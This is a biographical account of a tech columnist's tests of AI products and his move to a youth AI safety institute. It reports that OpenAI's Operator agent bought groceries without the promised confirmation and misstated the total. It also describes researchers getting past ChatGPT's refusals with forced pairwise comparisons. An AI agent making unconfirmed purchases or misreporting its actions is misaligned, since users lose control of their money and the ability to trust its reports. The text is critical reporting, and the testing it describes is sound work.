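An AI agent takes actions for its user, so its mistakes can cost money. OpenAI released one, Operator, in January 2025 to customers paying $200 a month (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator controlled its own web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Fowler used it for a week and described the results in February in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Operator booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but it got a calendar date wrong and could not negotiate with a customer service agent.

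Fowler also asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month, but it had missed a minus sign, and the plan was actually $13 less than his current one. When he asked for the full price, Operator gave the correct total and found in the small print that the bill would later rise by $16.

Fowler then asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there, and walked away. He learned from an alert on his phone that Operator had ordered eggs. They were priced at $13.19 and came to $31.43 with delivery, fees and a tip, but Operator reported the total as $19.68.

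OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase. It admitted the mistake, promised stricter confirmation requirements, and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally" did not ask, which confirms that Fowler's case was not the only one. AARP quotes an OpenAI employee who conceded, while Operator was still a preview, that it "fails miserably at a lot of things".

Fowler returned to the question he had asked about the Echo when OpenAI released a web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. If users agreed, Atlas stored "memories" of what they read and did online, and ChatGPT drew on these in later conversations. OpenAI said Atlas was not supposed to remember medical records. But *ChatGPT just came out with its own web browser* (2025) cited a test by Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in which Atlas kept a memory about registering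 for reproductive health services and another with a real doctor's name. OpenAI later said it had improved its systems and that Atlas was not meant to remember details of a user's medical care, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025).

Users could delete memories or block them for particular sites. Fowler compared these settings to the controls of a 747, because there were many of them but not just anyone could use them. He credited OpenAI with not training its AI on the contents of people's browsing by default, and thought it too early to say whether the browser was useful enough to justify the data it gathered.

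### Medical advice

For a column in November 2025, Fowler picked 12 medical conversations from 47,000 ChatGPT chats that the Post had collected. Users had made the chats public by creating share links, perhaps without realising that anyone could read them. Fowler asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to grade the answers. *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'* reported an average of 6.5 out of 10, with four perfect scores and four failures.

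One perfect score went to an answer about an uncommon liver problem, a question Wachter admitted he would have got wrong himself. Another went to a reply to someone who had described a cough in detail, including when it started and how much it hurt. The worst answer, which scored 1, made a joking case for two unproven antiparasitic drugs to a man with a testicular tumour, and did not mention that standard treatment cures about 95 percent of such cancers. In a middling answer, ChatGPT listed possible reasons a friend had fainted without asking how the friend was now. Wachter thought that a patient could not tell the good answers from the bad ones because all of them sounded equally confident.

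OpenAI replied that its newer models were much better at giving accurate information and asking follow-up questions. Fowler asked the latest version some of the same questions. It still didn't ask how the friend was, but it did recommend the emergency room, and Wachter raised the score from 6 to 7. The score for the cancer answer rose from 1 to 3.

These scores are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for measuring how common errors are. Fowler chose the chats himself, and even if the dozen had been random, four failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 14 to 61 percent. Larger studies measure error rates better. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes one, a controlled study in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots. The chatbots reached the right diagnosis 34 percent of the time,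 no better than people using a search engine, partly because participants left out information. Wachter had found the same weakness in the fainting case.

On 26 January 2026 the Post published Fowler's test of ChatGPT Health, a new service that could read a user's medical records and fitness data. In the column, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), Fowler gave the service 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, but his doctor told him that his risk of a heart attack was very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless".

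ChatGPT had relied heavily on the Apple Watch's estimate of how much oxygen Fowler could use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are 13 percent too low on average. ChatGPT had also treated changes in his resting heart rate as meaningful, although the big swings came whenever he bought a new watch. Adding his medical records raised the grade to a D.

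Fowler then asked the same question repeatedly, and ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B. Claude, a rival chatbot from Anthropic, gave grades from C to B-minus. One user's results were enough to show that at least some of the grades were wrong, because the same person's heart cannot deserve both an F and a B for the same decade. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic said that chatbots vary by nature. Both companies said their products were not meant to provide clinical assessments. Fowler asked why the bots had not declined to give a grade, as they had declined to predict when he would die.

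MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) questioned one of Fowler's criticisms. He had faulted both bots for not suggesting a blood test that his doctor later ordered, but the doctor had already judged him to be at low risk and may have ordered the test only to reassure him.

The article also described a much better experience, that of US health official Amy Gleason's daughter, who has a rare disease. Gleason said her daughter uploaded her medical records to ChatGPT Health after a clinical trial turned her down. It answered that the daughter seemed to have a milder bowel condition than the one that had excluded her. MedCity News does not report whether the trial's doctors agreed. Even if they did, her story would not contradict Fowler's, because finding an overlooked detail in a long medical file is a different task from grading heart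 health using noisy sensor data.

### What a few trials could prove

Like the iPhone experiment, these tests could show that a failure happened but not how often, and Fowler tended to ask the questions most likely to expose one. In *What is AI doing to our kids?* (May 2026), he described his former position as that of "one columnist with a Best Buy receipt and 1,400 words".

The products also changed quickly. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT five months after the egg column, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, less than a year after its release. The reviews are therefore of little use to someone choosing a chatbot today, but they remain useful as a record of what companies released and how they responded when products failed. His retests of Bard, TurboTax and ChatGPT are more informative in this respect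 than the first trials, because he checked whether a promised improvement had arrived.

### His views on AI

In most of these columns, Fowler objected to companies releasing AI products before they worked. "If AI is in your product, it needs to work," he wrote of the tax chatbots. He thought companies should test privately until a bot could answer correctly or say that it didn't know, and he suggested that they should be liable for harm from bad answers. In his view, a disclaimer only shifted responsibility onto people who could not judge the advice. He repeatedly called users guinea pigs, and was angriest when they were teenagers or ill.

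He saw value in the technology. In 2019 he told Harvard Magazine that a modern consumer could marvel at a new product and still see the danger in it. In 2026 he wrote that AI had "huge potential to unlock medical insights and widen access to care", and he enjoyed using ChatGPT Health to plot his data and see how his activity had changed after he had children. He also thought agents might help people get past misleading ads and buried privacy settings, two of his old complaints about the web.

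He said much less about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a disaster for all of humanity. In the 2023 column on eating disorders, he complained that the industry was "talking up the hypothetical future risks of powerful AI like in Terminator movies" while neglecting problems in products that millions of people already had. He did not say how likely he thought those future risks were. After the egg purchase, he called Operator a "rogue computer" and wondered what a later agent might do with access to his work email, thermostat or car.

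## The 2026 layoff and the move to testing AI for children

On 4 February 2026 The Washington Post laid off a third of its staff. Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Jeff Bezos' mass layoffs at the Washington Post*, that the paper was eliminating its sports section, its books coverage and several foreign bureaus. After an online meeting, employees received an email whose subject line told them whether they still had a job. Fowler was among those laid off. Roush (2026) noted the same day, in *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs*, that he had started a newsletter on Substack.

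The Post would not say how many people it employed, so outsiders could not work out how many jobs were lost. In the newsletter's first full post, Fowler wrote that the paper had cut most of its technology reporters and more than 300 other journalists. The cuts left the paper without a technology columnist or a reporter assigned to investigate Amazon, which had been Caroline O'Donovan's job.

Matt Murray, the executive editor, told staff that the Post "can't be everything to everyone". He said that its structure dated from when print was its main product, that it published far fewer stories a day than five years earlier, and that it had fallen behind in video. The Post would concentrate on subjects where it had authority and a distinctive voice, including politics, national affairs and security. These reasons explain why the Post wanted to be smaller, but not why technology was among the subjects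 it cut. Fowler wrote that management had not explained that decision publicly or to him.

In a press release about the Post's future, Bezos said, "the data tells us what ...". Fowler answered with data from the Pew Research Center. The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country had fallen from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent. Half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. He concluded that readers craved the kind of coverage the Post had just cut. But people can distrust technology companies without wanting to pay for articles about them. His better evidence was that his Amazon columns had often been among the paper's most read, though he gave no figures.

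### A study of 20 million queries

Early in 2026 Fowler also wrote about geographic and racial bias in ChatGPT. He and Kevin Schaul charted and mapped the chatbot's assessments of American cities and states for the Post, according to FlowingData's *Regional biases and stereotypes in ChatGPT models* (2026). The underlying research, by Kerche, Zook and Graham of the universities of Oxford and Kentucky, used 20.3 million ChatGPT queries. Their paper, *The Silicon Gaze*, came out on 20 January, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026).

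ChatGPT normally won't say which state has the laziest people when asked directly. The researchers got around this by naming two places and asking which was better or worse in some respect, then calculated percentages from the answers. Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026) reported that they compared 91 American cities on qualities such as food, governance and business climate. Comparing every pair of cities takes 4,095 questions for each quality.

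ChatGPT ranked Mississippi as the laziest state, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* described racial divides in how the chatbot ranked neighbourhoods.

OpenAI objected that the prompts had forced ChatGPT to choose and that the researchers had used older models. The first objection limits what the rankings mean, because a forced choice can turn a slight tendency into a clear order, and someone asking an ordinary question about Mississippi may never see that tendency. Still, a model without such associations would not be expected to favour one state so consistently. Kerche and colleagues also argued that bias is intrinsic to generative AI, so developers cannot simply correct it, but tests of one company's chatbot, even 20 million of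 them, cannot establish that on their own.

Fowler had asked the tax chatbots only 16 questions, too few to reveal such a pattern. Three months after the layoff, he said his main reason for taking a new job was the chance to test on a larger scale.

### Crash tests for chatbots

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026, with an annual budget of $20 million and Fowler as its first new employee. It modeled the institute on independent crash tests, which show buyers which cars are safe and give manufacturers a standard to meet. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, that such tests, which began in the mid-1990s, had encouraged changes that save thousands of lives a year.

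The institute planned to write safety standards for children's AI, test products against them and publish the results as ratings. It would also release open-source tests that developers could run on their own models. John Giannandrea, a former head of AI at Apple who joined the institute's board of advisers, told CNN that companies already compete on benchmarks and that the industry needed one for harm to children. The other advisers included paediatricians, a former US education secretary and the chair of Stanford's computer science department.

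Part of the testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make a product fail. Stanford's Brainstorm lab, whose psychiatrists had worked on the Meta AI study, is a partner. People can change direction mid-conversation and find failures that nobody predicted, but they are slow. An automated test sends a prepared set of prompts and scores the answers, so the institute could repeat it whenever a company changed its model. It will mostly catch problems that someone thought to include. Two technical partners, Transluce and Humane Intelligence, are helping to build these tests. In the summer, Fowler wrote in *Our first priorities* (2026) that people had run all of the institute's product testing so far.

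A chatbot is harder to rate than a car because companies may update the model every few weeks, and its answers depend on the wording of the prompt and the length of the conversation. Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, told Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that he thought the technical work would be easier than agreeing on the standards.

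The comparison with cars also depends on people being able to choose the safer product. In July, the Youth AI Safety Institute gave its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", to the AI answers in Google Search. It called them "unavoidable" and said they were not safe, reliable or accurate enough to be children's default source of answers. Parents who agree cannot easily avoid a feature built into the search engine their children use, so the rating would have to work mainly by putting pressure on Google.

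### Why Fowler took the job

After losing his column in the layoff, Fowler chose to join a testing organisation rather than look for another column. "Why join a nonprofit? In a word: testing," he wrote in his newsletter on the day of the launch. He explained that keeping up with AI took more resources and time than a columnist had. The institute's eventual goal was to test dozens of the most popular AI products regularly and to examine the models behind them before and after release.

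His other reason was his children. His four-year-old liked to show toy monster trucks to Google's Gemini app, and had seen so many AI-generated videos that Fowler doubted the child would believe a platypus was real. Fowler wrote that helping his children deal with AI was already one of his biggest jobs as a father, and that he had decided to make it his job as a journalist too.

He described his position, Head of Public Engagement, as "a kind of editor-at-large". He works with researchers, doctors, psychologists and educators, and turns their findings into something families, schools, policymakers and technology executives can use. He also planned to continue the newsletter and publish in other outlets. He still explains products to the public, much as a columnist does, but a team now carries out the tests, and he speaks for an organisation that sets standards.

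### The dispute over funding

The institute's funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT. On 14 May John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, said he was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". But he thought the idea sounded good on the surface, praised Fowler's background in product reviews and sincerely wished him luck.

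Fowler had already told readers that the funders "get no say over what we publish", and that Bezos's ownership of the Post had not affected his criticism of Amazon. Gruber quoted both statements but was not reassured. Reed gave Hendrix a similar answer a week later, adding that companies yelled at Common Sense Media about its ratings all the time. The institute bars current employees and affiliates of its funders and partner organisations from its board of advisers.

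These rules cover direct interference, but not the possibility that a funder will stop paying or that staff will soften a report for fear that it might. Fowler himself draws a comparison with the Post, which left him free to criticise Amazon. That freedom did not guarantee continued funding for his work, and the paper abolished his job. There is no evidence that it did so because of his Amazon columns.

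The Youth AI Safety Institute has a mix of funders, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. By December, its *We're crash-testing AI* listed the Walton Family Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, several financiers and the Bezos Family Foundation, which Jeff Bezos's parents founded. The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much of the budget comes from AI companies.

### A funder's product fails

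The best evidence of the institute's independence is how it treats its funders' products. On 7 October it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that makers of some of the products the institute evaluates help fund it. The institute also called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer a safe version. That demand came close to advocacy, which Reed had said in May the institute would not do.

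OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and settings that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17, on 18 August. The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. Once its accounts had the new features, it repeated the same prompts to see what had changed. It used more than 4,000 prompts altogether.

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It was worse at recognising when a teenager needed help from a person. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95 percent pass mark on three of the five especially severe harms.

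The biggest disagreement was over alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, sometimes for up to an hour, and received no alerts. They did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that alerts depended on an account's history, not on how serious a message was. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the testing took place before the accounts were fully linked.

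Both explanations fit the results, since the older accounts had a longer history and had been given time to finish linking. Testing fully linked accounts with no sensitive history would help settle the question. OpenAI later said only that most of the testing "may have" taken place too early, in a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). Even if it did, a parent who had just set up the controls could miss an alert during those first hours.

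The timing of the links does not explain the missed crisis referrals. OpenAI told Fried that, in its own larger dataset, users under 18 received more hotline information during the period. That could be true even if ChatGPT missed a quarter of the cases that called for it.

The institute and OpenAI also disagreed about what the product should do. Teenagers could leave a study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, even during hours when their parents had set it as the default. The institute counted that as a failure, but OpenAI said it had allowed this on purpose after consulting teenagers and education experts. Testers also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the user claimed to be 13. OpenAI said it relied on several signals, not just a stated age, and could take up to two weeks to decide.

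The rating shows that the institute was willing to publish a severe judgment on a product linked to one of its funders. It is weaker evidence of how the institute treats its other funders. Anthropic's Claude was rated "moderate risk" in March, before the launch, and the institute still listed that rating in late August. The harsh verdict on Google Search is little evidence of independence because Google is not on the list of funders.

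### Surveys, and Fowler's role since the launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute has also published research on how young people use AI. In *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Common Sense Media's research director described a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, including more than a third of nine-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Even a good version designed for teenagers would not be meant for these children. Other releases listed by the institute covered explicit AI-generated images, mental health apps, and teenagers who let AI do the critical thinking in their schoolwork.

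Fowler's public comments for the institute have mostly been about standards. Kauffman's *'AI is not your friend'* reported on a podcast in which Fowler said that companies "shouldn't be experimenting on our kids". He also warned that AI does not make the choices a person would when a child is in crisis or needs someone to trust. In his view, public standards should push companies to compete on safety so parents do not have to solve the problem alone.

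Fowler calls the institute "pro kid", and neither for nor against AI. In May he wrote that his son might someday benefit from an AI tutor more patient than Fowler himself, if it was safe and helped the boy learn. He had not decided whether to keep his children away from AI as much as possible or help them master it. He was more worried about their human skills than their AI skills.

Tom Siegel, who became the institute's executive director after the launch, led the ChatGPT tests and presented the results. In KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*, he recommended that teenagers not use the product. Fowler was still Head of Public Engagement in the summer of 2026, and nothing public indicated by early December that he had left.
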